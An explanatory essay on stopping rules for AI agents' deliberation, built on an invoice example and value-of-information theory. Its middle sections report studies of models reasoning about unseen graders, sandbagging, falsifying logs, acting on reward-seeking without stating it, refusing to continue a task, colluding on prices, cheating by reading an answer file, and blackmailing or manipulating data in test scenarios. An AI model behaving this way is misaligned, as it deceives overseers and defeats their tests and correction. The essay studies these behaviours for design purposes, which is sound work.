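# When an AI agent should stop deliberating about speculative, high-stakes hypotheses

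## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or moving money, with little supervision. Today it is usually a large language model with access to tools. Before acting, it can reason about what might go wrong. This reasoning has no natural end, because there is always another possibility that is very unlikely but would matter enormously if true. For example, the agent might be inside a simulation, or a stranger's wild threat might be sincere. Designers have to decide how much an agent should think about such possibilities and what it should do when it stops.

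### An invoice and two worries

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. It can pay each one immediately or hold it for a person to check, which costs $300 in late fees. The ordinary worry is that a criminal has hijacked the supplier's bank account. The agent estimates a 2% chance of this, and the company would lose $10,000. The exotic worry is that the payment will set off a disaster costing a trillion dollars, through some chain of events nobody can spell out. The agent estimates a one-in-a-billion chance of this. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the person's check would catch either problem.

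The standard way to compare the two options is by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

| | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay: ordinary worry | 2% | $10,000 | $200 |
| Pay: exotic worry | 1 in a billion | $1 trillion | $1,000 |
| Hold the invoice | certain | $300 | $300 |

If the agent considers only the ordinary worry, it should pay, since holding would cost a certain $300 to avoid an average loss of $200. Adding the exotic worry raises the expected loss from paying to $1,200, so the agent should hold. The decision therefore depends on the least credible consideration. The same would be true of the next invoice, because the exotic worry isn't specific to this supplier. A company with 1,000 invoices a month would pay $300,000 a month in late fees because of it.

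The result also depends on a probability that nobody can estimate. Given the $200 already at risk from fraud, the exotic worry changes the decision if and only if its probability is above one in ten billion. No method exists for telling a one-in-a-billion chance of this disaster from a one-in-ten-billion chance. For fraud alone, the break-even point is 3%, and a company with decent records has some evidence about whether its own rate is nearer 2% or 4%. Philosophers call it Pascal's mugging when a barely credible promise or threat determines what an expected-value maximiser does because its stakes are so large.

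A designer cannot easily avoid the problem by rejecting expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the classical result, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. If a person's preferences satisfy three conditions (on ordering, continuity and independence), there is a utility scale u on which that person always prefers the option with the higher V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where each p is the probability of an outcome x. Utility measures how much an outcome matters and need not rise in step with dollars, which leaves some room in how to value large stakes. But a designer who wants the agent to dismiss the exotic worry still needs a reason, and its tiny probability is a poor one.

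### Rare risks and speculative ones

Plenty of sensible work deals with tiny probabilities. The airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, among 38.7 million flights in 2025. Over 2021–2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million a decade earlier, according to IATA's head, Willie Walsh, in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*. Hardly anyone would say that people working to lower that rate further have fallen for a Pascal's mugging.

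*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects cases like this. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash less than once in a million flights. Airlines still fly aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse the failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Astronomers search for asteroids, although the essay puts the chance of a planet-killing impact at roughly one in a million to one in ten million per century. Small risks also accumulate. The essay roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million risk of injury, which adds up to nearly one in five for someone who does it once a day for seventy years.

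Aircraft designers also work with probabilities as small as one in a billion, which is their usual limit per flight hour for a catastrophic system failure. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers how to calculate such an average probability and has a separate part on justifying the assumptions and data sources used. The invoice agent's estimate of one in a billion has no such documented justification.

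A commenter under the forum essay draws roughly the same line, saying that a tiny probability is a problem when it lacks robust support and could be off by many orders of magnitude. Another commenter describes how someone arrives at such a figure by multiplying five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. The product can then be uncertain by a factor of 100,000, whereas a single factor of ten was enough to change the invoice decision.

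A speculative high-stakes hypothesis is a claim that has little evidence for or against it but would matter enormously if true. It also lacks a track record. A company can count its past frauds, but nobody has a list of earlier payments suspected of triggering catastrophes and how each turned out. The feature most relevant to deciding when to stop is that more thought is unlikely to settle the matter. An agent that suspects fraud can compare the account number with the one on last year's invoices. If it spends an hour considering whether the payment might trigger a catastrophe, it produces more stories about how that could happen, and with equal effort it could produce as many about how a late payment could cause one.

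How strange a claim sounds does not determine whether it is speculative. Suppose the agent reads in a message that someone replaced every supplier's account number with the same one overnight. The claim sounds absurd, but the agent can check it in a second. A claim also stops being speculative when evidence comes in. A limit based on how outlandish a claim sounds will therefore apply to the wrong claims.

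### Deciding with limited means

Expected utility theory, read literally, ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. The statistician Leonard Savage complained of this in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. He pointed out that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

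In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon criticized the same assumption in economics, whose "economic man" has ample knowledge, stable preferences and whatever skill in calculation the problem requires. Simon's alternative, bounded rationality, means deciding well given limited time, memory and computation. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he traced the idea to 1930s Milwaukee, where two agencies that ran the city's playgrounds kept quarrelling over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. They couldn't use the textbook method of balancing the marginal return of one against the other, because no one could measure either return.

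Simon proposed satisficing for people in that position. The decision-maker forms an aspiration level, a view of how good an option needs to be, and takes the first option found that meets it. Other economists, including George Stigler, preferred to keep maximising but include the cost of search, so that the search ends when another step costs more than it returns. Simon had shown that the two approaches can be formally equivalent in simple cases such as selling a house. The practical objection to maximising was that stopping at the optimal moment requires estimating the costs and returns of further search, in a situation that is already too complicated to work out.

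Satisficing would let the agent pay or hold the invoice without considering the exotic worry, but whoever sets the aspiration level largely decides in advance which it does. An agent told to take the first action whose expected cost from well-documented risks is under $250 would pay the invoice. If it were instead told to accept no action on which those risks could cost more than $5,000, it would hold the invoice.

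Computer scientists mostly followed the other line, which takes into account the resources that search uses. They call it metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) describes it as solving the problem of how to solve a problem. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) states the ideal for language models. The value of a computation is the improvement it can be expected to bring to the decision, minus a penalty for the resources it uses, and when no possible computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

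Deliberation is the computation an agent uses to decide what to do before it acts. Language models read and write in word fragments called tokens, and their deliberation consists mostly of reasoning tokens, the intermediate ones they generate to work out an answer. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. Developers cannot read these tokens through the company's interface but pay the same rate for them as for visible output. They can therefore measure the cost of deliberation in money, whereas Savage and Simon could discuss it only in general terms.

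The model has considerable control over how much it thinks. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes a model that judges for each request whether to think and how much. Developers can adjust this with an effort setting that ranges from "low", which skips thinking on simple tasks, to "max", which puts no constraint on its depth. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) argues that current agents lack a way to tell how hard a task is without much computation. This seems especially difficult when a task is easy except for one worry that the agent could analyse indefinitely.

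### Three questions in place of one

Deciding whether an agent should stop worrying about a possible disaster involves at least three questions: whether it should think further, how it should act after it stops, and whether it should report the matter to a person.

In everyday tasks, it does little harm to treat whether to keep thinking, what to do, and whether to tell someone as a single decision. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) treats an agent's opening move as one choice among answering, asking for clarification, requesting support and abstaining. That works when the obstacle is a missing file or an ambiguous instruction, because the person who hears about the problem can also fix it. But nobody the agent can ask is able to settle a speculative, high-stakes hypothesis, and in that case the three decisions can vary independently. An agent with such a worry about an invoice can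 stop thinking and pay it, stop thinking and hold it, or hold it and keep thinking. Holding the invoice is a safe default, meaning an action with a known, modest downside that the agent can take without settling the hypothesis. With any of these options, the agent may or may not tell someone.

Telling someone need not cost $300, because the agent can pay and attach a note that takes perhaps a minute of a colleague's attention. But a colleague who gets a thousand notes a month about trillion-dollar disasters will stop reading them and miss the one about the hijacked account.

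A stopping rule sets when an agent stops deliberating and acts, but it doesn't determine what the agent does next unless its designer specifies that too. The crudest such rule is a cap on tokens. OpenAI warns that a model can hit the cap while still reasoning. The developer then gets an incomplete response, which may contain no visible answer, and still pays for the tokens. For the invoice, this would be the worst outcome. The agent would have neither paid it nor passed it to a person, and late fees would keep accruing though nobody had chosen to incur them.

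These questions sometimes overlap. Phoning the supplier to confirm the account number gathers information, but it is also an action that alerts whoever answers the phone. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) similarly notes that agents that operate software may have to interact with the environment to get an observation, so not every step towards a better decision is purely internal computation.

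### Two ways to go wrong

Deciding not to think leaves the agent with whatever it believed at the start. That is fine for the bet on a digit of π, but it is a blunder for the supplier's account if comparing two numbers would have exposed the fraud. Anthropic cautions developers that steering Claude to think less often can lower quality on tasks that benefit from reasoning. An agent that stops thinking about an exotic worry also has not learned that the worry is false. Another commenter under the forum essay observes that heuristics against Pascalian arguments are meant to save scarce time, not to make beliefs more accurate.

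Deciding whether to think also takes computation. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built an agent in which a separate controller chooses what to work on next and when to stop. The controller's calls count against the same budget as the work. On a benchmark of long program-reconstruction tasks, one model scored 71.5% with this controller and 63.7% when it made the same choices in single steps. At small budgets, the overhead could hurt performance. Paying an invoice is a small-budget task, so an elaborate procedure for deciding how long to deliberate about it could easily use more computation than it saves.

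An agent can make two opposite errors. One is to deliberate endlessly, rebutting one remote possibility after another while the fees mount. These possibilities can also concern the agent's own situation, as in metagaming, a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. The other error is to dismiss a true alarm, as when an agent that has learned to reject far-fetched claims about payments rejects one that is true. A blind spot is a class of real dangers that an agent dismisses because of a limit on its deliberation. Dahal and colleagues describe a similar pair of failures in ordinary problem-solving, where a controller with poor judgment may keep using its budget on an approach that has already failed, or may discard a right answer that one of its workers has found.

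People notice endless deliberation sooner than a blind spot, because it shows up within the month as token charges and late fees. An agent with a blind spot costs little and finishes on time, and its record shows no failures until the first alarm that turns out to be true. Airlines can learn from near misses between accidents, but a hypothesis without a track record offers none. A designer who sets the limit on deliberation by watching costs will therefore keep tightening it, and the accounts won't show when it has become too tight.

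## How far-fetched hypotheses take up reasoning in current agents

The best-documented cases of language models reasoning at length about remote possibilities concern the model's own situation rather than trillion-dollar disasters, such as whether someone is secretly grading its work or whether the conversation is real. These possibilities are harder to dismiss than the invoice agent's far-fetched worry because some of them are true.

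### Reasoning about an unseen grader

In March 2026 OpenAI, which works on the subject with the testing group Apollo Research, published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The study traces how metagaming grew while the company was training o3, one of its reasoning models. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. For a model, it means reasoning about grading or oversight, whether in training, testing or ordinary use. This includes wrong guesses about what a grader wants, but excludes thinking about a grader that the instructions fully describe.

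The researchers examined versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, in which automated graders score a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage aimed at capability and came before any safety training. On tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), the share of attempts in which o3 stated that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no alignment tests. On capability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Training seems to have made o3 consider whether it was being tested more often, but the model did not become significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when researchers asked it afterwards.

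Much of the study concentrates on five simulated situations, called environments:

- In Impossible Coding Task, the model gets a software job that cannot be done, and the researchers see whether it claims to have finished.
- In Sandbagging QA, it learns that a high score on a quiz will stop its developers from deploying it, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose.
- In Log Falsification, it has recorded readings above a required threshold, and its instructions push it hard towards a goal that honest logs would harm.
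- In Powerseeking Survey Falsification, it answers a private survey about future upgrades and must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking.
- In Prisoner's Dilemma, it plays a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal for points.

In one quiz, the instructions told the model not to use code for its calculations. It considered whether anyone could see code that it ran inside its private reasoning, and obeyed because it concluded that they could. On the coding task, it speculated about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its answer. On the survey, it considered a wider range of theories about what might earn a reward as training went on. It began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for overseers that nothing in the task had mentioned, and it sometimes searched the files for a grader.

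In Log Falsification, the share of attempts with metagaming climbed steadily while the number of reasoning tokens per attempt stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. A token budget alone would therefore not remove metagaming. An invoice agent with a tight budget might skip comparing account numbers and still speculate about who is watching. The researchers counted the attempts that contained metagaming, not the tokens it used, so we can't tell from their figures how much of a budget it takes up.

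The researchers also ran a second version of Sandbagging QA in which a low score, instead of a high one, would block deployment. In both versions, the model was told that it was in an evaluation, but reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the original version, which gave the model an incentive to fail on purpose.

### What happened after safety training

The released o3 had been through further training, including training meant to align it. In three of the environments, metagaming changed as follows:

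| Environment | Attempts with metagaming, late in capability training | Attempts with metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In Sandbagging QA, misaligned actions rose along with metagaming, from 1.7% of attempts to 10.8%. In Log Falsification, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell to 2.7%. The drop in metagaming has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for good reasons and so stopped considering the grader, or it may have learned to leave the grader out of its written reasoning while still taking it into account. Both would produce the same transcripts, and OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish them. Training directly against visible reasoning could make the second explanation more likely.

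Some evidence suggests that a model can act on such thoughts without writing them down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested two versions of o3 on tasks designed to reveal whether it was trying to please a grader. The models wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action aimed at pleasing it in 39–42%. They took at least some of those actions without mentioning the grader, so a designer who counts mentions will underestimate how often a model acts on such thoughts.

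Visible metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI found it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates come from different models and are not comparable. Both count only flagged cases that reviewers then confirmed by hand, so the true rates may be higher. In the confirmed cases, the model never showed awareness of its actual setting.

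The habit also appears in models other than o3. OpenAI reports the same increase in more recent training runs, and Højmark and colleagues cite early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and tailored their output to it.

### The dispute over the transcripts

One critic of the study objects to its central distinction. Players of a tabletop game have a shared rulebook that defines what belongs to the game, but a model has only its prompt. Two people might send it the same coding task, one believing that the grading shouldn't concern the model and the other expecting it to consider how they will judge the result. The model has to reason about the sender's intentions to tell which is the case, and that reasoning may already count as metagaming under the study's definition.

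The critic's main example is a transcript in which o3 gets one benchmark question nested inside another and must say whether the inner text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model reasons at length about what this phrase could mean and which dataset it came from. The critic found the phrase just as obscure, and worked out the official answer only by looking up the paper behind the dataset.

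One of the study's authors replied that the critic had treated the most confusing case as typical. The study included it to show how tangled such reasoning can become, but the author conceded that the text should have said so and that the field needs better definitions. In a plainer case, a model taking a capability test may decide not to cheat because a monitor might be watching, even though the task mentions no monitor. The two also disagree about how often models cheat in everyday work. The critic uses recent models daily for programming and almost never sees them cheat, while the author thinks most users see it fairly regularly.

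The clearer cases are enough to show that metagaming exists, but the criticism raises a problem for anyone designing a limit on deliberation. A rule against thinking about how others will judge the work would also stop an agent from working out what its user wants. The invoice agent needs to consider what its employer would think is a good decision, which is similar to considering what a grader would reward.

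### Taking the present for fiction

When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, it refused to accept that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The model's training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accused Karpathy of trickery. It accepted the date once it could look things up.

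A user's account from February 2026 is more worrying, because by then the model could search the web. The user asked Gemini 3.0 Pro some factual questions and read its reasoning. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model treated current news reports as possible satire or an alternate reality. On another question, it took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as evidence that someone was testing how it handled imaginary futures. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after constructing an elaborate hypothetical in which that answer would be correct. If a model interprets every contrary fact as part of a test, no evidence can settle the question and let it stop deliberating.

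Stating the date might not settle the matter. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller open models in two ways. One test asked directly for the current year. The other gave openings such as "In 1960 there" to see whether the model continued in the past tense or in the present or future. The year at which the tense switches shows where the model implicitly places the present. Telling a model the year changed its direct answer as intended in 94.6% of cases but successfully shifted the implicit year in only 1.7%. The study did not test whether Gemini resembles these models, but if it does, Gemini could state the right date while still handling language as if 2026 were in the future. A commenter on the February account also suggested that Google had trained Gemini to distrust what it reads so that hidden instructions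 on web pages could not hijack it.

Nobody appears to have published how often this behaviour occurs, how many tokens it uses, or how later Gemini models respond to the same questions. The February user said it happened often and took a lot of time and tokens, but gave no figures. Attackers can also cause this kind of waste deliberately with an overthinking attack, which is input designed to make a model reason far more than its task needs.

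### The vending machine and the FBI

Gemini's doubts about the date mostly use up tokens, but an agent that acts on a wild explanation can lose its business. This happened in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which language models ran a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived on the morning it was due. When restocking failed, it concluded that the business was collapsing and announced its closure. When the daily fee kept leaving its account, it treated the charges, $24 by its own count, as theft and emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. Each time the program prompted it to continue, it refused, at one point citing the laws of physics as proof that the business no longer existed.

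The agent always had a safe default, which was to wait until the next morning, at a cost of $2, and check the inventory again. Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a supplier one second to pay $30,926.50, although the supplier had sent the goods.

Lack of ability does not explain these failures, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 in net worth over its five runs, compared with $844.05 for the one person who tried the task. Overloaded memory does not explain them either. The day a model's memory filled up was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the day its sales stopped, and some models stopped making sales long before their memory was full.

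An agent can also fail by waiting, since it has little reason to do anything else when its default action carries no penalty. When the researchers removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, its sales did not increase, and it seemed to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day.

Those models are now long out of date. The successor, Vending-Bench 2, covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could end the year with about $63,000, far more than the best models earn. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk at an engineering conference, Petersson (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third. Two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable, had done worse than Opus 4.7. In a version with competing machines, Claude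 Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

The failures Petersson now describes are mostly misconduct rather than meltdowns. For example, agents have fixed prices with competitors and invented rival offers to bargain down a supplier. His company decided that vending machines were too easy, and now has AI agents running a real café and shop.

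### Reasoning about a hypothesis and acting on it

An agent can consider a strange possibility at length and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. Something like this happened in the survey environment of the metagaming study. Over training, o3 used more and more tokens to reason about oversight and reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect its conduct by training copies of o3 on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. For a copy made from a late stage of capability training, beliefs about the unseen grader largely determined whether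 it kept the promise. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader in its documents rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from an earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A model can also raise a legitimate concern and then ignore it. At a radio station run by Andon Labs, a listener asked Gemini for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it. The company copied the station's history into a simulation and repeated the request 25 times with each of several models. Petersson reports that Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. In some trials, Gemini noted the song's history and the need for care in its reasoning, then played it anyway. An agent's written doubts are therefore poor evidence of what it will do, so anyone evaluating a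 limit on deliberation has to check the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

### When the suspicion is correct

Many of these suspicions are accurate. The training that produced o3's metagaming did include a grader. Developers test models constantly and also monitor some real use. When a model faces an odd scenario with a convenient temptation, a test may be the most likely explanation, in which case the hypothesis is no longer speculative. A slide from Petersson shows that in one Vending-Bench run, Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because, as it correctly noted, the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

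An agent that correctly recognises a test may still behave badly. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied Gemini in three sets of artificial scenarios, including one in which it could avoid being wiped by blackmailing an executive. A second language model read Gemini's reasoning and judged whether it had recognised that the scenario was artificial. In attempts where it clearly had, its rate of unethical actions was hardly lower than usual. Its behaviour varied with the purpose it attributed to the scenario. It behaved better than its average when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In one case it called the situation a classic ethics test, then manipulated the data while remarking on how clever the puzzle was. These are associations, and the researchers had no direct evidence that the beliefs caused the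 behaviour.

An agent may not take a safe default even when it is offered one. In one of the scenarios, Gemini had 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. The instructions told it not to cheat, but it could open the file containing the answer. In a second version, the instructions added that it could give up by submitting −1 with an explanation. This reduced cheating somewhat, but Gemini still often looked at the answer or got around the puzzle in other ways.

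Designers should aim for an agent whose choices don't depend on whether it is in a test. Training it instead to assume that it is never in one would teach it something false, and it might then dismiss real signs that something is wrong with its surroundings. If the invoice agent suspects that its supplier is simulated, it can still pay a correct invoice and hold one with a changed account number. Those decisions are right if the supplier is real and harm no real customer if it is simulated, so the agent doesn't need to find out.

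## Estimating what another step of thinking is worth

An agent can leave open whether its supplier is simulated because neither answer would change what it does with the invoice. The general principle in decision theory is that information is worth only as much as it can be expected to improve the decision that follows. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard put this principle into mathematical form for information from outside sources, such as a test or a survey. AI researchers then applied the same mathematics to information that an agent produces by thinking.

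### The price of an answer

Howard's calculation compares choosing now with choosing after learning the truth. The difference between the two is the value of perfect information:

VPI = E[maxₐ U(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[U(a, θ)]

Here a is an action, θ is the unknown fact, and U(a, θ) is the value of taking action a when θ is the truth. E means the average over everything θ could be, weighted by probability, and maxₐ means picking the best action. The two terms differ only in the order of E and maxₐ. In the left-hand term the agent learns θ and then picks an action, and in the right-hand term it has to pick before learning θ.

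In the invoice example with only the ordinary worry about fraud, the chance of a hijack is p = 0.02, the loss is L = $10,000 and holding costs C = $300. If the agent has to choose now, it pays, with an expected loss of $200. If it could learn for certain whether the account was hijacked, it would pay the genuine invoices without loss and hold the 2% that are fraudulent, for an average cost of 0.02 × $300 = $6. Perfect information is therefore worth $200 − $6 = $194.

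Real checks are imperfect. Suppose that comparing the account number with last year's costs $5 in computing and staff time, catches 90% of hijacks and never raises a false alarm. The agent would hold 1.8% of invoices, which costs $5.40 when averaged over all invoices. It would still pay the 0.2% that are fraudulent and slip through, which adds an average of $20. Its expected cost falls from $200 to $25.40, so the check is worth $174.60, or about $170 after subtracting its $5 cost.

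These figures count every dollar of expected loss equally, however it arises, which suits a company that pays thousands of invoices. For a decision-maker who dislikes risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the increase in expected utility that information brings from the most one should pay for it. The paper advises against using the utility measure when attitudes to risk are important.

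In Howard's calculation, free information never has negative value, because the agent can always ignore it. The calculation omits the harm that some hypotheses can do merely by being considered.

### A ceiling set by the safe default

How much could it be worth to settle a hypothesis with far larger stakes? What follows is a fresh derivation from Howard's definition, not a result from the literature. Without information, the agent takes the cheaper option, so its expected cost is the smaller of pL and C. With perfect information, it holds only when the hypothesis is true, at an expected cost of pC. Subtracting one from the other gives

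VPI = the smaller of p(L − C) and (1 − p)C

as long as L is larger than C, since otherwise the agent would never have a reason to hold. The expression p(L − C) applies when the agent would otherwise have paid, and it measures the disasters that the information prevents. The expression (1 − p)C applies when the agent would otherwise have held, and it measures the late fees that the information saves. Since (1 − p)C can't exceed C, the value of perfect information can't either. The table keeps the probability at 2% and raises the stakes.

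| Possible loss L | Expected loss from paying | Best choice without information | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $200 | Pay | $194 |
| $15,000 | $300 | Either | $294 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | Hold | $294 |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | Hold | $294 |

For the exotic, one-in-a-billion worry on its own, perfect information is worth almost exactly $300. It is still worth $300 if someone claims that the disaster would cost a thousand times more. This is because an agent that spends more than $300 on finding out ends up worse off than if it had just held the invoice, whatever it discovers and regardless of its attitude to risk.

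Large stakes can decide whether the agent pays or holds, but they can't justify unlimited thought about the choice. A designer who gives the agent a safe default also limits how much deliberation can be worth.

The ceiling has three limitations. The most serious is that it needs a default whose cost doesn't depend on the hypothesis. Suppose the agent also thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a late payment will cause a trillion-dollar disaster. Paying now then has an expected cost of $1,000 and holding has one of $1,300, but an agent that knew the truth could avoid both disasters for almost nothing. Because neither action is a safe default, perfect information would be worth about $1,000, and its value would keep rising with the stakes. Strictly, the ceiling is valid only if holding never turns out more than $300 worse than the best available action.

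The formula also covers only one hypothesis at a time, but hypotheses interact. When fraud and the exotic worry are both open, the agent holds the invoice, at a cost of $300. Learning that the exotic worry is false would be worth only $100, because the $200 risk of fraud would remain. While the exotic worry is open, the $5 account check is worth nothing, because the agent will hold the invoice whatever the result. Yet settling both questions would be worth $294. An unresolved exotic worry can therefore make a useful check look pointless, which is a more practical harm than wasted tokens.

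Finally, the agent has to set a single thinking budget for each decision and have every worry draw on what is left of it. Settling all the hypotheses about one invoice can't be worth more than $300 in total, since holding the payment deals with all of them. But an agent that allows $1 of thought for each new worry will have spent $1,000 after a thousand worries. The limits for individual invoices also add up over a month. If the same exotic worry applies to all of them, one answer could serve for all, so it would make more sense for the company to investigate it once than for the agent to reconsider it with each payment.

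### From information to thought

Thinking can provide information even though it brings in no new observations of the outside world. Sezener and Dayan (2020) explain in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* that a program with a complete model of its environment may still be unable to identify the best action because it hasn't done the necessary computations. Savage's bettor was in the same position with the remote digit of π. Sezener (2018) adds in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* that computations have value only indirectly, by changing actions.

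James Matheson extended Howard's idea to computation in 1968. That same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control a chess program's search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it in detail in the late 1980s. They divided a program's computation into small steps and asked how much each step could be expected to improve the decision.

Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper first published in 1990, gives a formula for a game program that currently prefers one move and is considering whether to examine a rival move further. In simplified notation, the expected benefit of the step is

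∫ f(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x greater than α

where α is the estimated value of the preferred move, x is a value that the program might assign to the rival after the step, and f(x) is the probability density of that value. Results below α contribute nothing, because the program would still play its preferred move. If no possible result could change which move looks best, the step is irrelevant and has a benefit of zero. For a step that re-examines the preferred move, the benefit comes from the chance that its value falls below the runner-up's.

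When the invoice agent considers only fraud, it prefers to pay, with an expected loss of $200. Suppose that some thought about the supplier's history would change this figure to either $150 or $250, with equal probability. The agent would learn something but pay in both cases, so the thought is worth nothing. The same is true of any thought that can't change the action, however interesting or alarming its subject. If the two possible results were $50 and $350, the agent would hold the invoice in the second case and save $50. This would happen half the time, so the thought would be worth $25 before subtracting its cost.

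Most thinking about the exotic worry fails this test. An hour of it might halve the one-in-a-billion estimate or raise it by half. The expected loss from paying, including the risk of fraud, would then be $700 or $1,700, and the agent would hold the invoice either way. The decision would change only if the estimate fell below the break-even point of one in ten billion.

The agent might reach a new estimate without any evidence. The formula counts a revision as a benefit on the assumption that the new estimate is better informed than the old one. If the agent invents enough reassuring stories to lower its estimate to one in a hundred billion, it will decide to pay and calculate that it has saved $90. But the stories contain no information about the payment, so the saving isn't real. A designer therefore needs to know whether a line of thought tends to improve decisions as well as whether it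 tends to change them.

Games allow a direct test of that, because the program either wins or loses. Russell's Othello program subtracted a penalty for the computation each step required from the step's expected benefit. It kept taking the step with the highest net value until none had a positive one. It beat a standard search program six games to two while examining about 76,000 positions, compared with the other program's 4.6 million.

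### Thinking as a sequence of choices

An agent rarely takes only one step of thought, and the value of each step depends on the steps that may follow. The usual way to represent this is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. In a metalevel decision process, the choices are about thinking. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, define it with four parts:

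- The states are the agent's possible beliefs. A belief b assigns probabilities to the facts that matter for the decision.
- The actions are the computations available to the agent, plus a special action, written ⊥, that ends deliberation.
- The transitions give the probability that a computation c will change belief b into a new belief b′.
- The rewards are negative for computations, since each has a cost. Choosing ⊥ earns U(b), the expected value of the best real action given what the agent then believes.

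The best that the agent can achieve from belief b is V(b), the larger of U(b) and the best value of E[V(b′)] − cost(c) over all computations c. The value of a computation is then

VOC(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − cost(c) − U(b)

The value of a computation c is how much better the agent can expect to do by carrying out c and continuing in the best possible way than by acting immediately. All the costs of c and of continuing are subtracted. If this value is zero or negative for every computation, the agent should choose ⊥, which means it stops deliberating and acts.

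*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014, first published in 2012) proves that if each step of deliberation in such a process has the same cost, the expected number of steps under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. Combined with the ceiling from the safe default, this means that the invoice agent should never expect to spend more than $300 deliberating about one payment, whatever disasters it can imagine.

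The result limits the average number of steps, not the maximum. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, which it can simulate. A success and a failure cancel out, so after one of each the agent has the same beliefs it started with and should continue if simulations use few resources. Occasionally this goes on for a very long time. The best policy still stops with probability one, but no fixed number of steps is always enough.

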